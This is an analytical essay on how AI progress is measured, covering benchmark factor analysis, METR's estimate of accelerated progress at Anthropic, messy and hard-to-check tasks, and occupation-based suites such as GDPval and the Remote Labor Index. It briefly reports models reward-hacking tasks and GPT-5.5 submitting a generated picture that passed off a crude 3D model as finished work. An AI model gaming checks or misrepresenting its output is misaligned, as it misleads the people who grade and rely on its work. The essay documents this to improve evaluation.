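The studies disagree about whether any component after the first is worth keeping. A common test compares each component with what random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. In *One Capability or Many?* only the first component passes, while in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* up to three do.

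They also differ on what the second component separates. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it explains 7% of the variation and separates school arithmetic and short programming exercises from harder science and mathematics. In Epoch AI's analysis, Greg Burnham called the second component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues summarize this as strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. The errors in their index show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A set of benchmarks without images could not have revealed a weakness in vision, so the second component depends partly on which benchmarks the researchers include.

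A single general factor does not always explain most of the variation in scores. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in many languages, finds that a model's general strength explains 66.7% of the variation on tests of language understanding. On reasoning tests, 46.3% of the variation comes from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. These deviations are typically about 12 percentage points, while differences in general strength are about 6 points. The paper concludes that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

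Even a factor that explained 90% of the variation would be weaker evidence than it sounds. New models are better than old ones at almost everything, and this alone makes scores rise together. For example, twelve skills might have nothing in common except that developers improve all of them every year. If release dates make scores vary twice as much as everything else does, measured in standard deviations, any two of these skills will have a correlation of 0.8. The first component will then explain 82% of the variation, slightly more than in *One Capability or Many?*. Comparing only models released around the same time would be a better test, because it removes most of this effect.

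The benchmarks may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its 75% factor partly to a defect in current testing, which is that many benchmarks measure the same thing. It proposes adding more basic cognitive tests to cover what those benchmarks miss.

The most serious problem for measuring progress is that correlations don't measure how fast each capability improves. If models' capability in law were always half their capability in software, the two would be perfectly correlated and a single factor would explain all the variation, yet law would be improving at half the speed. Factor analysis can reveal a domain that hardly improves at all, because its scores will be mostly noise and will correlate weakly with the others, but it can't distinguish steady fast progress from steady slow progress. So even if one ability drives all scores,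 a suite that leaves out some domains can still misstate the average rate of progress.

### The doubled pace at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, which relies partly on an index of this kind. Anthropic's version of Epoch's index shows a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's own range is wider, at 1.3 to 3, and its baseline is the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

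METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks. It is less certain how the speed-up affects broader, less clearly defined work, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate may be too high because the index focuses on verifiable tasks, but METR also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which would make the estimate too low.

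Comparing the rate of improvement after October 2025 with the rate before it, as a ratio, partly avoids the problem of leaving out slow domains. If a domain improved at half the general rate before that date and still does, it has sped up by the same factor as everything else. The ratio is misleading if some domains sped up more than others, which is a real possibility if much of the speed-up came from better training on verifiable tasks.

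Suppose progress on the tasks in the index became 1.9 times as fast while all other work kept improving at its old pace. If the two had been improving equally fast and the index represents 60% of work, overall progress became 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.54 times as fast. If the index represents only 40%, the figure is 1.36. Leaving out the other work matters less for this ratio when that work was already improving slowly, because it contributed little to the old average. In the earlier example, where the suite's 60% of work improved at three doublings a year and the rest at 0.6, the average would rise from 2.04 to 3.66 doublings a year, a factor of 1.79.

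The 1.9 estimate is uncertain even for the tasks in the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), different analysis choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

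The estimate also depends on models that the public can't test. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the acceleration but grants that the public models alone could also have been read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Epoch AI, which tracks the best released models from all developers, says its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence of a doubling across the industry. The two results are compatible, since one company can speed up while catching up with or overtaking the others.

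Accelerations are also hard to detect reliably. Ho and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR used a different index and its own analysis, so this error rate doesn't apply directly to its result, but a change of slope over a single year needs supporting evidence.

METR had such evidence, including interviews and internal measurements. But METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers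 go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### Work outside every benchmark

Confidence intervals for an index describe how much the result might change given the scores and benchmarks in the data, so they don't account for missing domains. Adding similar benchmarks can make the result look more certain than it is. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight without adding information. Twenty more mathematics tests could narrow the interval around an index's growth rate without making the index more representative of office work.

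The method also favours domains that developers already test often. A benchmark can help link models only if many of them have been tested on it, and Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks that developers reported in 2025 each appeared in only one company's announcements, so newer and less popular fields are the hardest to include. Users of the method can choose other benchmarks or give some more weight, but only where scores are available.

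Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In a related analysis, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify, and says it would like more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

METR's November tests included designing useful evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at the scoring. None of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used resembles either task, so their estimate of 0.55 units a year does not depend on how quickly, if at all, models are improving at such work.

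## Experiments that change the task: automatic checks, mess and judgment

Software differs from management or law in many ways, so if models improve faster in software, comparing the fields can't show which difference is responsible. Some researchers have therefore stayed within one field and changed either the task or how people grade it. Most of them wanted to know how much depends on whether a program can check the result, since that affects how developers train and test models.

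### Why checkable tasks might improve faster

Reinforcement learning trains models on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and cheaply. In a common form of the method, the model attempts the same task several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group, then adjusts the model to make attempts like the better ones more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.

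If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. The model learns most from tasks it completes some of the time. Such tasks are also the best at distinguishing between models in a test suite.

Grading by people is much slower than automatic testing. To grade a million attempts, a test that runs for ten seconds would need about 2,800 hours of computing, which can be split across many machines. An expert who spends 15 minutes on each attempt would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

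People also disagree about what counts as a good result, which makes each verdict less informative. Let a be the share of bad attempts that a grader passes, and b the share of good attempts that the grader fails. The average difference in reward between a good attempt and a bad one then shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b, and the number of attempts needed to detect it grows roughly as

1 / (1 − a − b)²

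If both error rates are 20%, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many attempts. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones because the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards. Automatic graders have this problem too. When METR announced the January suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it said it had generally revised or removed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily "reward-hack" the task, which means passing without doing what the task was meant to require.

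How much this mechanism speeds up progress on checkable tasks depends on what developers train on, and they don't train on everything a program can check. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. A program can grade that code, but the models have to write it without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't accelerate there because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without such tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 scores from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer), so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

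A blogger who reviewed Kwa and colleagues' paper thinks the most important thing to know about a month-long task is whether its result can be checked. The reviewer expects some models to succeed half the time within five years on tasks with a "test oracle", a dependable way to tell whether the result is correct, perhaps through better scaffolds and prompts rather than much larger models. Much real software work has no such oracle. It may be unclear what a correct result would be, and some mistakes have irreversible consequences.

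### Messier tasks in the same suite

METR tested a related idea on its own tasks. A messy task is one with unclear goals, hidden context, other people involved, or mistakes with serious consequences. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the original version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder than their tasks. These included a real-world source, use of a limited resource, the possibility of an irreversible mistake, surroundings that change while the model works, and a need for real-time coordination. Each feature a task had added one point to its messiness score. The team rated the HCAST tasks and the machine-learning research problems, but not the single-step tasks.

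The tasks were fairly tidy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on the messier tasks than their length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

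The slope of METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the resulting lag. Near 50% success, a loss of 8 percentage points lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.32, and on METR's suite each doubling of a task's length lowers them by about 0.6. One point of messiness therefore reduces a model's chance of success about as much as making the task 45% longer. A task with 8 points instead of the average 3.2 would be about as hard for models as a task of average messiness that is six times as long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, they would reach the messier task about ten months later. If the same relationship held for a research paper, the lag would be between one and two years. That last estimate extrapolates well beyond the tasks that anyone rated, and several kinds of mess together might have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

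These gaps are in how well models perform. To test whether models also improve more slowly on messier tasks, Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a tidier half, separated tasks longer than an hour from shorter ones, and tracked the success rates of successive models. Models had lower success rates on the messier half throughout, but they improved at a similar pace on both halves. The researchers found no evidence of a plateau or a much slower trend on the messier tasks.

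This is the most direct evidence against the idea that mess slows progress, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily. Each half had about 50 tasks before the split by length, so only a large difference in the rate of improvement would have been visible. The messier half was also not very messy. And a program scored every task, so if models improve more slowly on work that can't be graded automatically, neither half would show it.

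### When people grade the result

Two later METR studies kept the tasks the same and changed only the grading. The first, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), compared automatic tests with holistic grading, in which people judge whether the whole result is usable. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to merge into the projects without changes.

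Code that passed the tests often had too few tests of its own, missing documentation or poor formatting. METR estimated that fixing a passing solution would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. By that estimate the model had done much of the work, although it scored zero under holistic grading.

With only 18 tasks, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and the true merge rate could be around 15% even with no successes in 18. Even so, the pass rate is clearly higher than the merge rate. The study can't show whether the two improve at different speeds, because METR tested only one model.

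The second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), covers several generations of models, from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches that these models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. METR used that figure to allow for inconsistency in the maintainers' reviews.

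After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included code quality and violations of the projects' conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). On average, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below test scores. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the models had no chance to revise their patches in response to maintainers' comments, as a human developer normally would.

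METR also estimated that the share of patches maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. It called this result shaky and only suggestive.

In this range of scores, measuring in percentage points would not make merge rates appear to rise much more slowly than test scores if the lag between them were constant in log-odds. Suppose successive models raise their test score from 40% to 75%, a gain of 1.5 units of log-odds. If the merge rate started at 20% and gained the same 1.5 units, it would reach 53%, a rise of 33 points compared with 35 for the test score. Either models were improving more slowly at writing code that maintainers would accept, or the difference came from chance and the small number of models and reviewers.

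The theory of verifiable rewards predicts this kind of slowdown. Developers can train on the tests, but they can't train as easily on a maintainer's opinion of the code. Automatic grading can also score models too low. In Dong and colleagues' audit of computer-use benchmarks, about one in seven recorded failures was really a success. Whether human graders lower or raise a model's score depends on which mistakes the automatic grader was making.

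### A checkable result that is slow and expensive

Some tasks are easier to check automatically than others. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. A program can measure every result, but each measurement takes substantial resources and good ideas are rare. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

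METR compared the cost of getting the same improvement from people and from models. It used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by Claude Opus 4.6 to calculate that people put in about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which a person becomes better value than a model.

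Six models each started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. At the human rate of improvement per dollar, that budget would buy about 4%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The newer models were clearly better than the older ones here, but it's impossible to calculate a doubling time from a series that begins at zero. The older models might have been close to a real gain or far from one. The Decoder also reports that the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

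The random noise complicates training as well as testing. If an improvement of 1% is hard to tell from chance, a program must do many expensive runs to determine whether to reward an idea. Models could therefore improve slowly at this sort of work even though its result is a single, undisputed number.

### METR's report of November 2026

In a METR report dated 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. They used longer and costlier tasks than before, as well as some tasks that depend on judgment.

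The longer tasks were meant to relieve a serious shortage of such tasks. In the spring, Joel Becker of METR had told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to about 8 or 20 hours. With the new tasks, the doubling time is about 110 days (3.6 months). That lies between METR's January figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so the longer tasks show no sharp slowdown. Because both the tasks and the models have changed, a modest change of pace could easily go unnoticed.

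For the two judgment tasks, METR chose work that gives no quick feedback. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A research team may need months to find out whether it can learn anything new from an evaluation. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, for which there is no test to pass.

Accounts of the evaluation designs seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if usefulness is the stricter standard, because a design may clear a threshold on a rating scale and still not be something a researcher would bother to run. Newsroom America doesn't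 define either standard, though, so this is only a plausible reading.

Finding no useful designs is stronger evidence of a low success rate when more designs were reviewed. If METR's staff had reviewed 10, a true success rate as high as 26% would still produce no useful designs 5% of the time. With 30 designs, a success rate of about 10% would produce none equally often. The result would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often METR's own researchers propose an evaluation that their colleagues find useful, since most research ideas fail. The NanoGPT contributors, for example, spent most of their time on failures.

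The models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. There is no answer key for these, so the correct scores have to come from somebody's judgment. A model could fall short because it reasons badly about the arguments, or because it weighs their virtues differently from the people whose scores count as correct. Training might quickly fix the second kind of failure for one group of judges without making the model any better at philosophy.

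Models' ratings for evaluation design rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. The ability is therefore improving, which is more than most of the evidence on judgment can show. But the ratings don't measure how fast it is improving, because the categories have no fixed distance between them. Crossing the bar might take little improvement if the older models were just under it, or a lot if they were far below it. Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

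The two kinds of work differ in how much of the necessary context they supply, as well as in how easy they are to check. To design an evaluation that METR would want, a model needs information about what METR has already tried and what its researchers are unsure about, and they may never have written much of this down. The coding tasks in the suite come with the information they require. If models do worse at designing evaluations, missing context may explain part of the gap, and better access to a team's documents might help more than a new way of training.

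Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. His reaction fits the results, which are stronger evidence that models do poorly on these tasks than that they improve slowly at them.

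OpenAI's internal figures suggest that agents do much better at some kinds of AI research work than at others. In *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Programs can test that code, so ease of checking can't fully explain the uneven results.

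### Research that the original authors would not accept

A whole research project includes some work that a program can check, such as writing code that runs, and some that it can't, such as choosing experiments and drawing conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

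The agents did all the engineering. The people who wrote the papers then judged the research and rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

This separates the two kinds of skill better than comparing different fields would, because the same agents succeeded at one and failed at the other within the same project. But the sample is very small, and two rejections in two attempts are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 78%, by the same calculation as for the evaluation designs. The original authors knew the questions better than anyone else, but they had already settled on their own approach, and another expert might have judged a different one more favorably.

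The study measures how well agents performed in mid-2026 but not how fast they are improving. GPT-5.6 Sol's similar result isn't evidence of stagnation, since one repeat with another developer's model can't show a trend. A yes-or-no verdict on a whole project would also hide a lot of progress. An agent might get much better at choosing experiments and still have every paper rejected because of how it interprets the results. METR had the same problem in its holistic study and got around it by estimating how long the remaining repairs would take.

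### Does skill carry over?

Some researchers expect training on checkable tasks to improve performance on other tasks nearly as quickly. Rein's argument about general training methods is one version of this view. A model that learns to debug programs has to keep track of a goal, notice when a plan isn't working and look for its own mistakes, and it would need the same skills to write a legal brief or design an evaluation. Developers can also extend the training to those other tasks by having people write detailed criteria for a good answer and another model apply them. People then don't have to grade each answer, though the model being trained may learn to satisfy the criteria without doing good work.

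Some evidence supports this view. Models improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones, the share of patches that maintainers would merge rose from one generation of models to the next, and ratings of the evaluation designs went up within a year. These gains mean that either something carried over or developers had another way to train these skills. But all three examples come from software or AI research, where the uncheckable work is closest to what developers train on, so carry-over to management or nursing might be much weaker.

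The evidence also doesn't show that the skills carry over in full. The merge study tentatively suggests a slower rate of improvement, and Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers how much carries over to be the central question. An invented example shows how hard that question is to answer. Suppose horizons on checkable tasks double three times a year, and all improvement on other work comes from carry-over. The table shows how far the other work would fall behind, on top of any initial gap.

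| Share of the improvement that carries over | Doubling time on other work | Growth of the gap in two years |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 months | None |
| 80% | 5 months | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 8 months | 8 times |
| 20% | 20 months | 28 times |

If half or less of the improvement on tidy tasks carried over to messy work, two years of repeated measurements would probably reveal it. If 80% carried over, the gap would grow by a factor of 2.3 in that time, which is close to the uncertainty METR's choice of tasks already adds to a single horizon estimate. The studies so far are small, and several cover only one generation of models. They make it unlikely that progress on messy software work has stopped while progress on tidy tasks continues, but they couldn't distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of five.

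## Tasks sampled from occupations and paid projects

Most of the suites discussed so far began with tasks that a program could grade. A few recent ones instead drew their tasks from a list of real work, called a sampling frame. A frame lets readers count what a suite omits, though it doesn't guarantee good coverage. If the list includes lawyers and the suite has no legal tasks, readers can see the gap and look up how many people do that work and what they earn.

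### From a list of work to a set of tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within these sectors, it includes the occupations with the highest total earnings among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. Practitioners in these 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation.

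Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) starting from the 64 job categories of the freelancing site Upwork. They bought most of their projects from freelancers who had already completed them, and obtained the brief, the input files and the delivered work. The 240 projects they kept include animations, floor plans, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

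Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US occupational database. For each task, they had GPT-5 write short scenarios that a worker in that occupation might face, rather than collecting real work. Language models answered the scenarios in at most 700 words, and people who had done the job rated the answers.

All three teams then removed a lot of work:

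| Suite | Starting list | What remains | What the filters remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 831 US occupations | 44 occupations | Mainly physical occupations; tasks that need conversation, extensive tacit knowledge, private data or proprietary software |
| RLI | 64 Upwork categories | 23 categories | Client contact, teamwork, open-ended jobs, results that take time to judge, most writing and legal work |
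| Worker-rated tasks | 18,786 O\*NET tasks | 11,536 eligible, 6,648 rated so far | Tasks on which GPT-4 expected a time saving below 10%; anything that a written answer to a short description can't complete |

Every remaining task is self-contained, and the model can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much self-contained prompts help by cutting them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, RLI and a third benchmark in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect better scores to accompany greater usefulness, but they don't think even high scores would imply that models could take over whole digital professions.

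### Who judges the work

Tasks sampled from occupations and paid projects include work that programs can't grade, so all three teams relied on people to grade it. For GDPval, experts from the same occupation compared the model's product with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess the source from the product's style, since one model occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same product agreed 71% of the time.

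Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work on each RLI project as at least equal to the professional's. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. The RLI team's own checks are better evidence. The team reviewed every recorded success and re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons, finding no wrongly recorded failures. However, a sample of 50 can only rule out an error rate above about 6%, which is more than twice the best score at launch.

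In the worker-rated study, people with at least six months' experience in an occupation scored each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits. The raters did not know that language models had written the answers. The study has 60,845 ratings of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

Human grading is expensive, but replacing it with an automated judge can badly distort the measured rate of progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on RLI, describes an automated judge that opened the files and tried to decide as a client would. Its developers adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models, which had an average success rate of 3.3%. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects,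 while people passed 8.3%. Between the earlier models and Opus 4.8, the log-odds of success rose by about 1.0 using the human verdicts and about 2.0 using the automated judge's, so progress would have looked twice as large.

One cause was that the judge did not notice that a picture was faked. GPT-5.5 had submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work AI models are still bad at.

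### The scores and how fast they rose

The rates below are in log-odds instead of percentage points, for the reasons given earlier.

In GDPval's first results, from October 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated 47.6% of its products as good as or better than the human ones. These figures are more than a year old, and today's models would probably do much better. For a rate, the most useful pair is GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. Their win rates were 12.5% and 39.0%:

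ln(0.39 / 0.61) − ln(0.125 / 0.875) = −0.45 + 1.95 = 1.50

Over 15 months, this is a gain of 1.2 a year. Both models were compared with the same human products and graded by the same method. Better instructions and tools also raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points, which is roughly two months of progress at the measured pace.

RLI's first results also date from October 2025, when the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. That is 38 projects out of 240, up from six. (The initial figure was 16.1%, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), it covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the tests.) The gain in log-odds is

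ln(0.158 / 0.842) − ln(0.025 / 0.975) = −1.67 + 3.66 = 1.99

The two publications were about eight months apart, which implies a rate of 3.0 a year. Manus had produced most of its work in June 2025, however, and counting from then gives 13 months and a rate of 1.8 a year.

The test conditions also changed a lot. In the first round, a project cost $2.34 on average to run and never more than $30, and some of the agents had a default limit of one hour. In the second, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The update gives no scores for the 2025 models under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the models. The set-up alone can make a large difference. In the first round, GPT-5 completed four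 projects with one set of tools and two with another.

Chance also makes the gain uncertain, because the first score is based on only six successes. If the projects are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1.1 to 2.9. Comparing models from a single developer suggests a lower rate than the headline rate. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, a gain of 1.4 in at most 11 months.

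Mertens and colleagues estimated the rate of improvement directly by modeling the chance of success as a function of a model's release date and the task's length. For the best models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

METR's suite provides an automatically graded comparison. On it, each doubling of the time horizon raises the log-odds of success on a given task by about 0.6. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes and GPT-5's was 214, which is 5.4 doublings, or a gain of 3.3 in log-odds. Those are the same two models as in the GDPval calculation. (A mathematics benchmark would be a poor comparison now that models have saturated so many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and log-odds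 that close to the top depend on a handful of problems.)

| Suite | Period | Gain in log-odds a year | METR's suite, similar period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | June or October 2025 to July 2026 | 1.8 to 3.0, with much better tools in the second round | 2.0 (doubling every 110 days) |
| GDPval | May 2024 to August 2025 | 1.2 | 2.6 (same two models) |
| Worker-rated tasks | Models from June 2023 to August 2025 | 0.4 | 1.7 (doubling every 131 days since 2023) |

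Taken at face value, performance improved about as fast on the freelance projects as on METR's tasks, about half as fast on GDPval, and about a quarter as fast on the worker-rated tasks. This is some of the better evidence that a suite of gradable tasks can overstate the speed of progress elsewhere. I'd trust the GDPval comparison most because it uses the same two models on both suites, but even there, one unit of log-odds may represent a different amount of improvement on each suite.

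The worker-rated result is the easiest to misread because inconsistent grading makes a real gain look smaller. Suppose raters wrongly accept 15% of bad answers and wrongly reject 15% of good ones. If the share of answers they accept rises from 60% to 70%, the share that are actually good has risen from 64% to 79%, a gain in log-odds of 0.71 rather than 0.44. Errors of that size would not be surprising when people are guessing what a manager would think. Correcting for them would narrow the difference from METR's suite but not remove it.

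### Two opposite headlines from one dataset

Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. They place that pace at the upper end of existing estimates, even though the same data gave the slowest rate in the table. The two results are consistent because of how success depends on task length.

In the data from Mertens and colleagues, success hardly falls as tasks get longer. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.31, or 0.093 for each doubling in length. The log-odds rise by 0.411 a year, so the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. If success fell with length as steeply as it does on METR's suite, by 0.6 for each doubling, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about 17.5 months. The doubling time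 is short because long tasks are barely harder than short ones, so a slight improvement is enough for models to complete much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues recognise this and prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

Time horizons fit the freelance projects even less well. The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents can write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily after that.

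Human time therefore predicts difficulty well in software, to some extent in GDPval's office work, and hardly at all in the other two suites. Extending METR's doubling time to work in general assumes a relationship that barely holds in two of the three suites outside software. For the same reason, we can't settle whether models improve more slowly at other work by converting every task into hours.

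### Did the freelance projects improve slowly or start late?

The July 2026 results make it more likely that models started improving late on RLI's projects than that they improve slowly on them. Models scored 2.5% in October 2025, although they had been doing hour-long programming tasks earlier that year. That score looked like evidence of little progress on real work, and in spring 2026 AI still failed at more than 95% of the projects.

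The low score was partly due to the choice of projects. Mazeika and colleagues left out Upwork's main writing categories because models could already do many of those projects, which would have made them uninformative. Leaving them out can also exaggerate the rate of improvement. If writing projects had made up 15% of the suite and models had gone from completing 50% of them to 70%, with the same scores on the other projects, the overall score would have risen from 9.6% to 23.9%. That is a gain in log-odds of 1.1, compared with 2.0 without the writing projects.

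The standard for success matters as well. A client rejects an animation if the voice-over is good and the drawings are childish, so a project fails when any essential part does. Imagine that every project has ten such parts and that the model gets each one right independently:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of completing the project | Expected successes in 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
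| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 69% | 2.5% | 6 |
| 83% | 15.5% | 37 |

Both steps are about 0.8 in log-odds for each part. The first would have barely changed the RLI score, while the second looks like the jump from Manus to Fable 5. The skills involved may have been improving steadily for years before the improvement showed up in the score.

The reasons for the early failures fit this account. Evaluators found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. Such problems can make a project fail even when the model has done much of the work, and better tools and more checking can fix many of them. Poor quality was more common, at 45.6%, and is probably harder to fix.

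For the same reason, fast recent gains on a suite of whole projects may overstate how quickly the underlying skills are improving. In the example, project success gains 2.0 in log-odds when each part gains only 0.8. RLI also has a more sensitive measure, in which evaluators compare two models' deliverables and choose the one closer to completion. At launch, newer models generally ranked higher on this measure even though all of them failed almost every project. The July update reports only completed projects, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on the comparison measure came before completion scores began rising quickly.

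### Which kinds of work improved

In all three suites, models do much better on some kinds of work than on others. On GDPval, the strongest models came close to experts on tasks from government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. The few early successes on RLI were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. Models failed almost all of the work that required visual checking, such as architectural models and games.

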